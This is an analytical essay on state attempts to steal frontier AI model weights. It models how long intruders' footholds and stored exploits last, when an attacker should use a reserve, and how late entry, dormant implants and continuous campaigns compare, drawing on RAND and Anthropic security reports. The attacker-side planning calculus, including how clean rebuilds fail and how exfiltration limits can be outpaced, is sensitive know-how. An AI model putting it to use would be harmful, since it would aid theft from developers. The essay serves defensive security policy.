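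**Suppliers and cloud providers.** A developer that rents computers can rebuild its virtual machines, but the cloud provider controls the physical servers and the software underneath. A state with access to the provider's systems therefore keeps that access when the customer rebuilds. Anthropic lists attacks on cloud providers among the threats it considered, and it requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including checks for tampering and approval for access. RAND recommends that developers monitor their entire supply chain, including air conditioners.

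A reinstall removes an implant only if the new copy is clean. If an intruder has altered the source code or the tools that turn it into finished programs, each rebuild will reinstall the implant. Signing software does not fully solve this problem. RAND notes that SLSA, a widely used set of rules for proving where software came from, does not rule out tampering with the source code. Control of the employee account system can also survive a rebuild, because a new cluster usually takes its list of users from that system. These footholds are the most likely to give an intruder access to machines the developer has not bought yet.

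**Recruited insiders.** Reinstalling computers does not remove an employee who works for a foreign state. An insider can restore lost access, learn where the developer has moved the weights, and tell the state when a new model is ready. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds insiders to the FlipIt game for similar reasons. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the methods behind a model can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen, so an insider can be useful without accessing the weights.

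An insider's access can change when they resign, change teams or lose permissions. Under RAND's SL3, a developer would let only about 20 people copy the weights and would screen everyone with access to them every six months. RAND cites a US Defense Department report that in almost 40 per cent of cases ending in conviction, others had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. But in May 2025 Anthropic excluded two groups from the scope of its third-level security standard: insiders compromised by a state, and "sophisticated insiders", who have or can request access to systems that process weights. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough to stop the strongest states without government help.

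### An intruder who arrived before the security did

A state might break into an AI developer while the developer is small and poorly defended, and still have access when the company tightens its security. Many of the new measures would do little to remove that access. Faster patching closes the flaw that let the intruder in but doesn't remove the implant. Buying from vetted suppliers protects new laptops but leaves the old ones in use. Background checks on new employees don't cover a spy hired two years earlier. Training staff to recognise fake emails does nothing about passwords already stolen.

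Other measures can remove the intruder or make its access useless, though each can fail.

| Measure | What happens to the old intruder | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reinstalling machines from a clean copy | Loses implants in the operating system | The implant is in firmware, on a device the company overlooked, or in the copy itself |
| Changing all passwords and keys | Loses stolen credentials | An implant records the new ones, as in Operation Highland |
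| Allowing only approved programs to run | Can no longer run its implant | The company built its list from whatever was already running |
| Comparing software with a gold image | Risks discovery | The company made the image after the break-in |
| Access to weights that expires and needs two people | Can no longer rely on one stolen account | Some route bypasses the rule |
| Limits on outgoing data | Stays inside but struggles to copy the weights | The limit is too loose, or the thief needs only part of the data |
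| Moving the weights to an isolated network | Keeps access to the old network, which no longer leads to the weights | Infected code or hardware moves too, or the network is not fully isolated |

The failures in the approved-program and gold-image rows have the same cause. Both measures treat the current state of the system as correct, so they protect an intruder who has already changed it. A developer can avoid this by building its reference copies from the original sources, but that is slower than copying a working system.

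Exceptions to a new security rule can also last for some time after a company announces the rule. In May 2025 Anthropic said it was still reducing exceptions to its new controls. Companies often grant such exceptions because an old system can't meet the new rule, which makes that system a good place for an intruder to remain.

If the developer rebuilds its network one part at a time, an intruder can return from a part that has not been rebuilt yet, as Velvet Ant did twice. A developer that suspects an intruder has been inside for a long time does better to build a separate network and move to it, taking as little as possible from the old one.

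Limits on outgoing data can slow theft even if the intruder is never found. Anthropic hopes that its limits will eventually make it very difficult to copy the weights without detection, even if an attacker has "otherwise significantly compromised our systems". For security level 4 (SL4), RAND suggests limiting the data that leaves the protected machines in a year to about 5 per cent of the size of the weights. At that rate, copying the whole file would take 20 years. But RAND warns that a thief may need only a compressed copy or part of the model, and advises developers to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller. A thief who could use the whole allowance would then need two years or less. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about these limits. Some called them very useful, while others called them both ineffective and harmful to normal work.

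Isolating the weights would be the most drastic reset, but it might not work. Velvet Ant entered an isolated network through systems that were online. The SL5 draft would prevent this by forbidding any link to an outside network. A state would then need an insider, an infected component or some other physical route to send commands to an implant and get data out.

### Changing clusters and forgotten machines

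The longest known footholds, such as Velvet Ant's, were on neglected machines. Similarly, *Flip the Cloud* (2015) notes that in the simplest form of the FlipIt model, an attacker who moves once keeps control forever if the defender never moves.

The systems that train and run frontier models are expensive, busy and often new, and many engineers watch them. An intruder there faces frequent resets even if nobody is looking for it, and is unlikely to last as long as Velvet Ant did on a forgotten server.

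AI developers also have neglected systems, including test clusters, office equipment and building controls. Fast growth may create more of them, because teams move on to new projects before shutting down old ones. Hidden access may last for years on such machines, but they usually don't connect directly to the model weights. To reach the weights of a new model, the intruder would still have to get past defences the developer added during the wait. The exceptions are old systems that still control new ones, such as a neglected account server or a build tool that nobody wants to replace.

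## When to use a reserve and when to keep waiting

A holder can lose a reserve by using it or by waiting, so it has to compare what it could gain by using the reserve now with what it might gain by using it later. Spy agencies face the same problem with a double agent, whom they want to save for an important deception but may lose if they wait. *Timing of cyber conflict*, a 2014 paper by Axelrod and Iliev of the University of Michigan, gives a formula for this comparison.

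### The Axelrod and Iliev model

The holder has one reserve aimed at one target and decides once a year whether to use it. It knows the present stakes, s, meaning how much it would gain by acting now, but for next year it knows only how likely each level of stakes is. The stakes would be very high in a war and might be close to zero in a quiet year.

Persistence, P, is the chance that a reserve left unused this year still works next year. Stealth, S, is the chance that a reserve used this year still works next year. S is normally lower than P, because an attack can alert the target. Both depend on the target as well as the tool, so the same exploit has a lower P against a company that patches promptly. The discount factor, w, reduces the value of later gains. Axelrod and Iliev set it at 0.9, so a gain of 10 next year is worth 9 today.

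Since the holder can't control the stakes, its best policy is to pick a threshold, T, and use the reserve in any year when the stakes reach it. With a higher threshold, the holder acts less often but gains more on average when it does. G(T) is that average gain. If a die roll sets the stakes and T is 5, the holder acts on a 5 or a 6, and G(T) is 5.5.

The value of the reserve, V, is then an average over two kinds of year. In a year when the stakes reach the threshold, the holder collects G(T) and keeps a reserve worth V next year with probability S. In any other year it collects nothing and keeps the reserve with probability P. Writing Pr(s≥T) for the chance that the stakes reach the threshold:

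V = Pr(s≥T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s≥T)] × wPV

Moving every term with V to the left side and dividing gives:

V = Pr(s≥T)G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s≥T)w(P − S)]

The numerator is the average gain per year. The denominator is the share of the reserve's value lost each year. The first part, 1 − wP, is lost even if the holder does nothing. The second is the extra loss from using the reserve, multiplied by how often the holder uses it. The best threshold maximizes V.

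In the same terms, acting now is worth s + wSV and waiting is worth wPV, so the holder should act when s is greater than w(P − S)V. The right-hand side is the holder's expected loss from acting, which is the added chance of losing the reserve times its value.

Three things favour waiting. If P is high, the reserve will probably still be there when a better occasion comes. If S is low, acting now probably uses it up. And if the stakes are occasionally enormous, one good occasion can outweigh many ordinary ones. Without that last condition there is no reason to wait. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals with stolen credit card details, who face about the same stakes every day and should therefore use a reserve at once and for as long as it works.

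### The best threshold under three sets of odds

Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. RAND's average exploit life implies a P of 0.865. Axelrod and Iliev assume in their own examples that using a reserve halves its chance of lasting another year, so S = P/2, or 0.4325. With a threshold of 16, the holder acts in one year out of three and gains 24 on average when it does:

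V = (1/3 × 24) / [(1 − 0.9 × 0.865) + 1/3 × 0.9 × 0.4325] = 8 / 0.351 = 22.8

The table repeats the calculation for every threshold and for two other reserves. The first loses its usefulness faster, with a P of 0.5, based on the assumption by Healey (2016), a researcher at Columbia University, that an unused zero-day has a half-life of about 12 months. The second lasts as long as RAND's exploits but is much harder to detect in use.

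| Threshold | Chance of acting in a year | P = 0.865, S = P/2 | P = 0.5, S = P/2 | P = 0.865, S = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 17% | 18.6 | 9.1 | 23.1 |
| 16 | 33% | **22.8** | 12.8 | 33.2 |
| 8 | 50% | 22.4 | 14.1 | 37.2 |
| 4 | 67% | 20.8 | **14.3** | **38.4** |
| 2 | 83% | 18.9 | 14.0 | 38.2 |
| 1 | 100% | 17.2 | 13.5 | 37.5 |

With RAND's durability estimate, the best threshold is 16. It drops to 4 if half of all unused reserves fail each year. It also drops to 4 if the reserve is durable and very stealthy, because a thief who goes unnoticed gives up almost nothing by stealing today and so should steal early and repeatedly.

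Finding the exact threshold matters less than avoiding a large mistake. In the first case, choosing 8 instead of 16 reduces the reserve's value by less than 2 per cent. But if half of all reserves fail each year, a holder that waits for a stake of 32 loses more than a third of the reserve's value. The average value also doesn't show the risk of losing the reserve while waiting. Even at RAND's loss rate, a holder with a threshold of 16 has a 21 per cent chance of losing the reserve before using it, and with a threshold of 32 the chance is 40 per cent.

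An S of 0.8 is hard to reach. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study of real attacks in which a zero-day attack lasted 312 days on average before anyone discovered it. At a constant loss rate, that makes S about 0.31, which leaves the threshold at 16. The threshold falls to 4 in the durable case only if S exceeds about 0.73, which means the reserve survives in active use for more than three years on average. A few of the intrusions that investigators have dated lasted that long, but most did not.

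### Stuxnet and three other cases

Axelrod and Iliev's main example is Stuxnet. They reason that it had low Persistence because it relied on four zero-day exploits. RAND's later data support this, since a chain of four such exploits without spares has only a 56 per cent chance of lasting a year. Its Stealth was high. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges gradually by speeding them up in short bursts, hid the change from the control panel, and went undetected for 17 months. The stakes were also high and would later fall, because delaying Iran is worth much more before it can enrich enough uranium for a weapon than afterwards. Low Persistence, high Stealth and high present stakes all favour using the reserve as soon as possible, which is apparently what happened. The attack disabled about 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges and delayed Iran's nuclear programme by roughly six months.

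This is a weak test of the model, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated all three quantities after the event, and adjusting three quantities can make almost any date look sensible. Their account of the Saudi Aramco attack has the same problem. That attack had poor Stealth, which favours waiting, so they explain its haste by supposing that Iran badly needed to show it was not passive. They explain China's routine industrial espionage, where the stakes on any given day are modest, by supposing either low Persistence or high Stealth against careless targets.

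Axelrod and Iliev conclude that a government chose badly in only one case, which did not involve computers. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, and China, which supplied 97 per cent of the world's rare earth exports, stopped exporting them. Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in their own production, so China could not use the same threat again. The power to cut off supplies had high persistence (P), because it could have lasted for years unused, and low stealth (S), because its use was bound to be obvious. A resource like that should be used only when the stakes are very high, and the detention of a fishing captain hardly met that threshold.

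### If the holder can replace what it loses

The formula assumes that a holder who loses the reserve loses all of V. This fits a spy with one irreplaceable source, but a well-funded agency can often find another exploit. If it can replace a lost reserve within the year at a cost c, measured in the same units as the stakes, then losing the reserve costs c instead of V, and the holder should act whenever s is greater than w(P − S)c. With the durable exploit from the table and a replacement cost of 4, the break-even point is about 1.6, so the holder should act whenever the stakes are 2 or more. A holder who could not replace the exploit would wait for stakes of 16.

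Some organisations already behave this way. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, the spyware company NSO Group reportedly kept several zero-day exploits and cycled through them as software makers issued patches. States also differ in how easily they can replace an exploit. DeSombre Bernsen (2025) found in *Crash exploit and burn* that American agencies put extreme weight on accuracy, trust and stealth, so they favour a few expensive exploits, while China has a far larger domestic supply of cyber talent and tools. If so, China should be readier than the United States to use an exploit for an ordinary purpose, because losing it matters less.

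The formula also covers only one target, but an exploit for common software works against many. In *Time Sensitivity in Cyberweapon Reusability*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Hall (2017) points out that an attacker can hit targets in different places simultaneously, or one after another, since victims often tell only a few agencies what happened. An attacker who strikes ten targets in one week gains ten times but loses the exploit only once. That raises G(T) in every row and makes acting more attractive, though each added target is another chance of discovery. Hall also notes that attackers can design for stealth, for instance by disguising each copy of the code so that antivirus programs don't recognise it. S therefore depends partly on the attacker's choices, and a state that expects to use a reserve repeatedly has reason to spend more on hiding it.

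### If the stakes keep rising

Axelrod and Iliev draw each year's stakes from the same distribution, so the stakes are no higher on average next year than this year. Many reserves don't fit that assumption. For example, a state that expects each new AI model to be worth more than the last expects the stakes to rise as it waits.

If the holder can use the reserve only once, and the stakes multiply by g each year, waiting one more year is better than using the reserve now only if g × w × P is greater than 1. At RAND's loss rate, the stakes have to grow by more than 28 per cent a year. If half of all reserves fail each year, the stakes have to grow 2.2-fold a year. Faster loss can therefore make waiting a mistake even when the stakes are growing.

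A stealthy thief can steal now and probably steal again later. With P at 0.865 and S at 0.8, stealing today lowers the chance of stealing next year by only 6.5 percentage points, from 86.5% to 80%. If next year is the last opportunity, waiting makes sense only if next year's theft would be worth more than 17 times as much as today's.

### When discovery costs more than the reserve

*Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, by Paulson and Griffin of Penn State, argues that Axelrod and Iliev's model could encourage states to attack "early and often" because it has no term for the damage that follows discovery, such as German anger over American spying on Angela Merkel's phone. It also argues that the stakes are too vague to measure, since politicians in a polarised government treat every situation as high stakes, and that tomorrow's stakes ought to depend on today's. The first objection is only partly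 fair, because Axelrod and Iliev write that the estimate of gains should include losses, such as the precedent that Stuxnet set for industrial sabotage, though they leave the holder to work them out.

Paulson and Griffin ask for a date rather than a threshold. Their holder gains G on the day it deploys the weapon, goes on gaining while the weapon stays hidden, and suffers a loss L in every year after the target finds it. If G and L stay the same from year to year, the value of deploying today is:

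V = G + G × wS/(1 − wS) − L × [w/(1 − w) − wS/(1 − wS)]

The values chosen for Stuxnet are G = 5, L = 2, S = 0.8 and w = 0.9. The later gains and the later losses are both 12.9, so they cancel out and leave a value of 5. If L were 3, the losses would be 19.3 and the value would be −1.4.

They prove that in such cases the holder should deploy the weapon either at once or never. Waiting reduces the expected value of a worthwhile deployment, because the weapon may stop working in the meantime, and it cannot make a bad deployment worthwhile. Their formula mistakenly applies P only to the first day's gain, so a weapon that had already failed in storage would still produce the later gains. If P is applied to every term, the rule still holds when gains and losses are constant. The rule is a useful warning that a state may do best never to use a working weapon, a result the threshold model never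 produces.

In a second version, the gain moves up or down at random by a fixed step each year. Paulson and Griffin simulated this 10,000 times over ten steps and recorded which date turned out best. With steps of 5 it was usually the last date, and with steps of 50 it was usually around the first year. With Stuxnet's numbers, the best date instead tended to be later when the steps were larger. It was always the first date with steps of 1, but in only about 35 per cent of runs with steps of 5. The method also picks the best date after seeing the whole path, which no government can do. Neither result is good evidence that uncertainty alone is a reason to act sooner or later.

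### How the US government decides which flaws to keep

Neither model includes the harm that a secret flaw can do to the state's own citizens. That harm is largely why the United States has the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw.

Before 2010 the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) alone decided whether to disclose or keep a flaw. Under the 2010 policy, an agency that found or bought a new flaw had to submit it to a board, which decided with advice from experts in several departments. A former White House staff member told Healey that this process then lay dormant while the NSA went on using its own process. In January 2014 President Obama made disclosure the default, and the White House took over as chair of the board.

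Michael Daniel, who held that chair, published nine questions for the board to consider. Some match the terms of the timing model. How likely someone else is to discover the flaw is a question about Persistence, and how badly the government needs the intelligence is a question about the stakes. Another is whether agencies could use the flaw for a short time and then disclose it, which would give them one gain before they gave up the reserve. Most of the rest concern harm at home, such as how widely critical infrastructure depends on the product and what a hostile state or criminal group could do with the flaw.

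Healey found several ways around the review. It did not cover flaws that agencies had discovered before 2010, and nobody had to reconsider a flaw the board had decided to keep. In 2016 the FBI paid to use a tool that unlocked an iPhone. The FBI did not learn how the tool worked, so it had no flaw to submit.

Healey estimated with high confidence that the government had kept fewer than ten new zero-days a year since 2014. The best evidence was a leaked figure for one year, when officials kept about two of the roughly 100 flaws they reviewed. He thought the government had probably kept dozens a year before 2014. He estimated with moderate confidence that the total stock was also in the dozens, and found it difficult to reach a figure above 50 or 60.

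These estimates cover only flaws in products that Americans or their allies make or use, which excludes flaws in a Russian missile system or a Chinese firewall. The size of the stock also depends on two guesses, that agencies use up about half of it each year and that an unused zero-day has a half-life of 12 months. A few months later, RAND published a median lifespan of just over five years, which would allow a larger stock if agencies were using fewer exploits than Healey supposed.

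Official figures have added little. The US government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, according to the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies. Ten of them had been reconsidered from earlier years, so officials do now sometimes reopen old cases. The appendix doesn't give the number of flaws kept. It also doesn't give the number of disclosed flaws that software makers had patched, because the agencies don't collect that information. The law requires a public appendix for each year since 2018, but only the one for 2023 had come out, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

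In 2016 Healey called the US government's process for deciding which flaws to keep secret excellent but in need of more transparency. Ten years later he and Daniel, who had run the process, argued in *After the Flood* (2026) that the number of flaws found by AI demands changes to how the government retains them. The scale alone makes this plausible, since a board of senior officials that reviewed about 100 flaws in a year would struggle with the output of a single AI scan. The NSA has also justified keeping some flaws by saying they were too obscure for anyone else to use, a category it called "NOBUS", for "nobody but us". That judgement is harder to defend once any company can have a model read the same code.

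The government now has a second body with a claim on newly found flaws. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, describes Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws that AI models discover. The White House created it by executive order, and the Treasury is among the agencies that manage it.

### Whether to use exploits before somebody patches them

If AI models are about to find many of the flaws that states have been hoarding, those states may want to use them before they are patched. This argument appeared in a forum post, *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Its writer, who says they have no substantial background in cybersecurity, suggests that the period before the patches arrive may therefore be unusually dangerous.

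Writing about the growing market for exploits, Axelrod and Iliev argued in 2014 that when more people search for flaws, P falls, the threshold falls with it, and holders act sooner. The drop from 16 to 4 in the table is an example. Some evidence suggests that P is now falling. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 in mid-November 2026, more than double the total for 2025.

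The post lists four reasons the argument could be wrong. One is that AI models may not find the same kinds of flaws as the people who built the most valuable exploits. The urgency depends on the program, so the holder of an exploit for an obscure office gateway has less reason to hurry than the holder of one for Firefox.

Waiting may also make sense, even at a higher risk of loss, because a crisis may be worth so much more than an ordinary day's spying. Suppose that a great crisis comes in one year out of twenty, that every other year offers a stake of 1, and that S = P/2. Under the formula, at RAND's loss rate, the holder should save the exploit for the crisis if the crisis is worth more than about 12 ordinary years. If half of all unused exploits fail each year, the crisis has to be worth more than about 50. A war over territory could easily be worth more than that, so a military planner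 might reasonably keep waiting when a spy agency with the same exploit should not.

The writer also suggests that holders who expect to get powerful bug-finding tools will value their present stock less, and so feel less urgency to use it. This seems only half right. Easy replacement makes losing an exploit matter less, but this applies equally whether it is lost to a patch or through use. In the rule for a replaceable reserve, a lower c always lowers the threshold, so although such a holder has no reason to panic, it has even less reason to save its exploits.

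Replacement might instead become harder. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that software makers who search and patch continuously could leave few exploitable flaws for government hackers to find. Scanning would then lower P, which favors using an exploit sooner, and raise c, which favors waiting. When P falls from 0.865 to 0.5, with S at half of P, the loss from using an exploit falls by a factor of 1.73. If scanning also makes a replacement more than 1.73 times as expensive, the holder should become more patient. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos We've Opened Pandora's Box* includes a forecast more favorable to spies, that every serious intelligence service will scramble to find new access with its own AI and new exploits will replace the old ones.

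The last objection is that the change was foreseeable, because models had been improving quickly for months before the announcement. Well-informed agencies may have begun using up their exploits earlier, in which case there would have been no sudden rush in April.

A holder that expects a patch can use its exploit to leave an implant, without stealing or breaking anything, and then keep waiting. At RAND's loss rate, this is a poor way to store access because stored exploits last longer than the footholds that defenders have found. If half of all exploits fail each year, most of that advantage disappears. The holder can also break in without losing the exploit, so it can have both the exploit and the implant until the patch arrives.

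## Could a state wait for years and still steal the later model?

A state that wants to steal an AI model that doesn't exist yet can prepare in three ways. With late entry, it saves its exploits and breaks into the developer only when the model is ready. With dormancy, it breaks in now and leaves an implant inactive until then. With a continuous campaign, it breaks in now, breaks in again whenever it loses access, and may steal each new model along the way. Under all three plans, the state must get in, stay in or keep a way back, reach the weights, and copy them out before anyone stops it.

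The estimates below assume that the later model is worth the wait and that the attacker can tell which one it is.

### What each plan loses during the wait

If the state breaks in late, it loses exploits while it waits. Nobody at the developer can notice the plan, because nothing has happened there yet, and the state can replace a patched exploit without touching the developer's network. But the developer may have stopped using the gateway that the exploits target, and the state arrives without knowing the network. It still has to find out which machines hold the weights, who can read them and how to get data out. The intruders who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 spent months on that kind of work, so six months inside an AI developer seems a reasonable guess.

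A state that leaves an implant dormant in a target's network can lose it if the target discovers it or rebuilds the network. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in early April 2026, the company put hardening its defences ahead of other work where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, retired old infrastructure, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had finished these changes by early summer. An implant from 2025 that relied on an old server, a standing account or an open outgoing connection could have become useless in those few months, even if nobody found it.

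Anthropic said it tightened security partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. If other developers do the same, the model the state has been waiting for will arrive with tighter security.

The SolarWinds intrusion, which began in 2019, involved a kind of dormancy on a very large scale. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who directs a RAND centre that studies security, says a Russian espionage group hid a backdoor in updates to SolarWinds' software. About 18,000 organisations installed it, but the group put further malware into only about 200 of them and left the rest alone. The group had about 14 months of undetected access.

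A state that runs a continuous campaign loses access repeatedly and has to use more exploits and effort to regain it, but its knowledge of the network stays current, so it needs the least time at the end. It can also steal things other than weights, such as algorithms. RAND estimates that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Algorithms are also harder to secure than weights because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. The main disadvantage of a continuous campaign is that repeated break-ins give defenders more chances to notice.

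### Three years of each plan

Suppose a state starts now and wants to steal the weights of a model that will be ready in three years. The calculation uses the following inputs, only two of which come from data.

| Input | Starting value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the state can break into this developer at all | 70% | Assumed |
| Yearly loss rate of a stored exploit | 0.145 | Measured by RAND, on exploits from 2002 to 2016 |
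| Chance that one event removes all five spares for a step within three years | 10% | Assumed |
| Yearly rate at which defenders find a foothold | 0.91 | Measured by Mandiant, on discovered footholds only |
| Yearly rate at which rebuilds remove a foothold | 0.69 | Assumed |
| Average time to get back in after losing access | 3 months | Assumed |
| Time inside needed at the end | 6, 2 or 1 months | Assumed |
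| Chance of finding a route to the weights | 50% | Assumed |
| Chance of copying them out before anyone stops it | 50% | Assumed |

At the values used here, a state that saves five exploits for each of the four steps and breaks in three years later has a 64 per cent chance that the whole chain still works. If it breaks in now and stays hidden instead, discovery and rebuilds together give a loss rate of 1.6 a year, so a single foothold has a 0.8 per cent chance of lasting three years.

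The calculation for the campaign is different because the state is sometimes inside and sometimes trying to get back in. At a loss rate of 1.6 a year, a foothold lasts 7.5 months on average. If getting back in takes three months, the state is inside for 7.5 of every 10.5 months, or 71 per cent of the time.

| Step | Late entry | Dormancy | Campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can break in at all | 70% | 70% | 70% |
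| Has a working chain, or is inside, when the model is ready | 64% | 0.8% | 71% |
| Keeps its place long enough to prepare the theft | 45% | 77% | 88% |
| Finds a route to the weights | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Copies them out | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All of these | 5% | 0.1% | 11% |

Most of the inputs are guesses, so the absolute figures are not very reliable. The comparison between the plans is somewhat more reliable, although it assumes the developer will be as hard to break into in three years as it is now. That assumption favours late entry, the only plan in which the first break-in happens after security has improved. If tighter security halved the chance of getting in by then, late entry would succeed about 2.5 per cent of the time.

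### Which input decides the result

The next table changes one or two inputs at a time and leaves the others at their starting values.

| Change | Late entry | Dormancy | Campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.1% | 11% |
| Half of all exploits fail each year, and the state replaces none | 0.3% | 0.1% | 11% |
| Footholds last four years on average, even with rebuilds | 10% | 8% | 16% |
| Getting back in takes a year | 5% | 0.1% | 6% |
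| Finding a route and copying are each 90% likely | 16% | 0.4% | 35% |
| Finding a route and copying are each 10% likely | 0.2% | under 0.01% | 0.4% |

How well dormancy works depends almost entirely on how long a foothold lasts. If it lasts four years, dormancy is nearly as good as late entry. Footholds that nobody has found may last that long. But the longest known footholds were on neglected machines, which are less likely to lead to a new model's weights, so the 50 per cent chance of finding a route is too high an estimate for dormancy.

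The last two steps affect the campaign's chance of success far more than keeping access does. That chance changes eighty-fold between the bottom two rows, while perfect access, with no gaps and no discovery, would raise it only from 11 to 17.5 per cent. A state that is good at getting back in has mostly solved the problem of tools that stop working, but it still has to get a very large file past the developer's limits.

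That file is much larger than what spies usually take. Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, estimates that a model with a trillion parameters would occupy a few terabytes. At two terabytes, it would be about 200 times the size of the SIM data that intruders took from SK Telecom, a theft the company noticed within days. Copying the model over an unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second would take less than five hours. At a hundredth of that speed, it would take more than 18 days, giving the developer that long to notice.

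If a state that entered late needed one month inside the network instead of six, its chance of success would rise from 5 to 10 per cent, close to the campaign's. AI is probably shortening that time. CyberScoop describes an intrusion that went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, and another in which AI agents did almost all of the work. Those victims were ordinary companies, and breaking into a developer that guards its weights closely should take longer. Still, a state gains less from entering years early if it can learn the network quickly.

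### Replacing tools, and replacing access

The usual argument for waiting is that a state may lose the tools it holds today but keep its ability to get new ones. For exploits, the calculation supports this. If half of all exploits fail each year and the state replaces none, late entry has a 0.3 per cent chance. If the state replaces each lost exploit in 52 days, a time based on what RAND's developers reported, the chance returns to 5 per cent, even with no spares. Quick replacement therefore offsets a nearly fivefold rise in the loss rate.

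States can also replace exploits in ways that companies cannot. Nevo points to Chinese regulations that require any researcher or organisation with a presence in China to report newly found flaws to the government, which passes them to its hackers. A capable attacker can also break into the channels people use to report flaws to software makers and see new reports as they arrive.

AI adds to the supply of exploits. According to CyberScoop, one workflow that Anthropic described used groups of AI agents to search the firmware of network appliances and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. At that rate, if one in ten became a working exploit, the workflow would produce about 14 a year. Maintaining a stock of 20 exploits when half fail each year takes about the same number of replacements, since some of the replacements fail too. But turning a possible zero-day into a working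 exploit takes much more work, and these were all in network appliances, so they wouldn't provide every step of an exploit chain.

Attackers may not need the strongest models for this, either. Fortune (2026) reports that some researchers think smaller, openly available models can already do much of what Mythos can. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) finds that state services are among the attackers using AI to automate each stage of an intrusion. In a July working draft, ekr (2026) judges that AI currently favours attackers in software security and may for some time.

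The argument is weaker for access. No public study has measured how long a state takes to return to a target that has evicted it. Velvet Ant returned several days after its second eviction, but it used a foothold it already had on a forgotten load balancer, so the case is better evidence for keeping backup access than for breaking in again. Besides a new exploit, an attacker would need to find a product the developer still uses, attack it without attracting notice, and learn what has changed.

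Repeated intrusions can also make later ones harder. At the starting values, a state that keeps returning for three years loses access about 3.4 times, about two of them because the developer discovers the intrusion. A developer that has found two intrusions will probably strengthen its defences. If the time needed to get back in grows from three months to a year, the campaign's chance of stealing the later model falls from 11 to 6 per cent. That is only slightly better than the chance from entering late, which gives the developer no warning.

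A gap in access when a model appears does limited harm, because the model remains worth stealing for some time. If the state can steal it at any point in the first six months, its chance of having at least a month to work with rises from 71 to about 95 per cent, since a state without access when the model is ready will probably regain it in time.

A state can also lose its ability to get new tools if software makers leave few flaws to find. Even new exploits for gateways and browsers won't help it steal a model's weights once the developer has truly isolated them. A state may stay skilled at breaking into ordinary networks for decades, but that may not be the skill it needs to steal a model in 2029.

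### How long a developer could protect its weights

Opinions differ widely on whether anyone can keep weights from a determined state for even two years. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that once AI speeds up a developer's research tenfold, its security should be strong enough that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing over two years. He did not think developers were on track for this and expected a scramble. By top priority he meant one of the few cyber operations a leading state cares about most in a given year, roughly the kind of attack that RAND's fifth security level is meant to stop.

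A critic who had worked in formal security replied that nobody should expect to protect a file in daily use against such an effort for two years. The critic argued that RAND's list of measures omits many standard spying techniques, and that no company would adopt the measures that matter most, such as full isolation and strict control of suppliers. In the critic's experience, organisations that hear what a high level of assurance requires usually refuse, install something weaker and treat it as equivalent. Others who share this view add that attackers have a large advantage against any system that needs the internet or gives thousands of people access.

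Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, accepts most of this, including that attackers need to succeed only once, that security slows research, and that no company has the resources to do everything alone. But he thinks weights are unusually easy to defend, because they are large and almost nobody needs to handle them directly. Customers and most researchers can send a model questions without access to its weights. The developer can therefore allow only certain kinds and volumes of message through its data centre's cables, and require several people to approve anything else. Brundage compares weights to the private keys behind secure websites, which people worldwide rely on every day although very few can access them. He does not think developers can protect most of their algorithmic secrets in this way.

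Whenever the model runs, its weights must be readable in the memory of thousands of chips, as the critic says, but Brundage is right that this does not require an open connection from those chips to the outside world. His solution depends on hardware protections that, by his own account, do not yet work at the scale of a large model, and on developers' willingness to accept the delays. His argument therefore better supports the claim that long-term protection is possible than the forecast that developers will have it in three years.

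Greenblatt's goal also leaves a patient state a fair chance of stealing the model. An 80 to 90 per cent chance of preventing theft for two years implies a risk of about 5 to 11 per cent a year. At that rate, the risk over three years is 15 to 28 per cent.

Today's developers appear to fall well short of the goal. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), the Financial Times reported in December that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five levels, which is meant to stop criminals, not governments. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were not fully at level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) also reports Anthropic's objection that RAND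 made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems.

The objection carries limited weight because Anthropic says much the same about itself. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic's protections still do not cover state attackers who use chains of new zero-days, and that Anthropic thinks no leading developer could stop them. The company lists ten controls on its weights, including a rule that powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour, so an intruder with a stolen login would have to keep stealing new ones. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but removed those caveats from the public version, so outsiders cannot tell which controls are weak.

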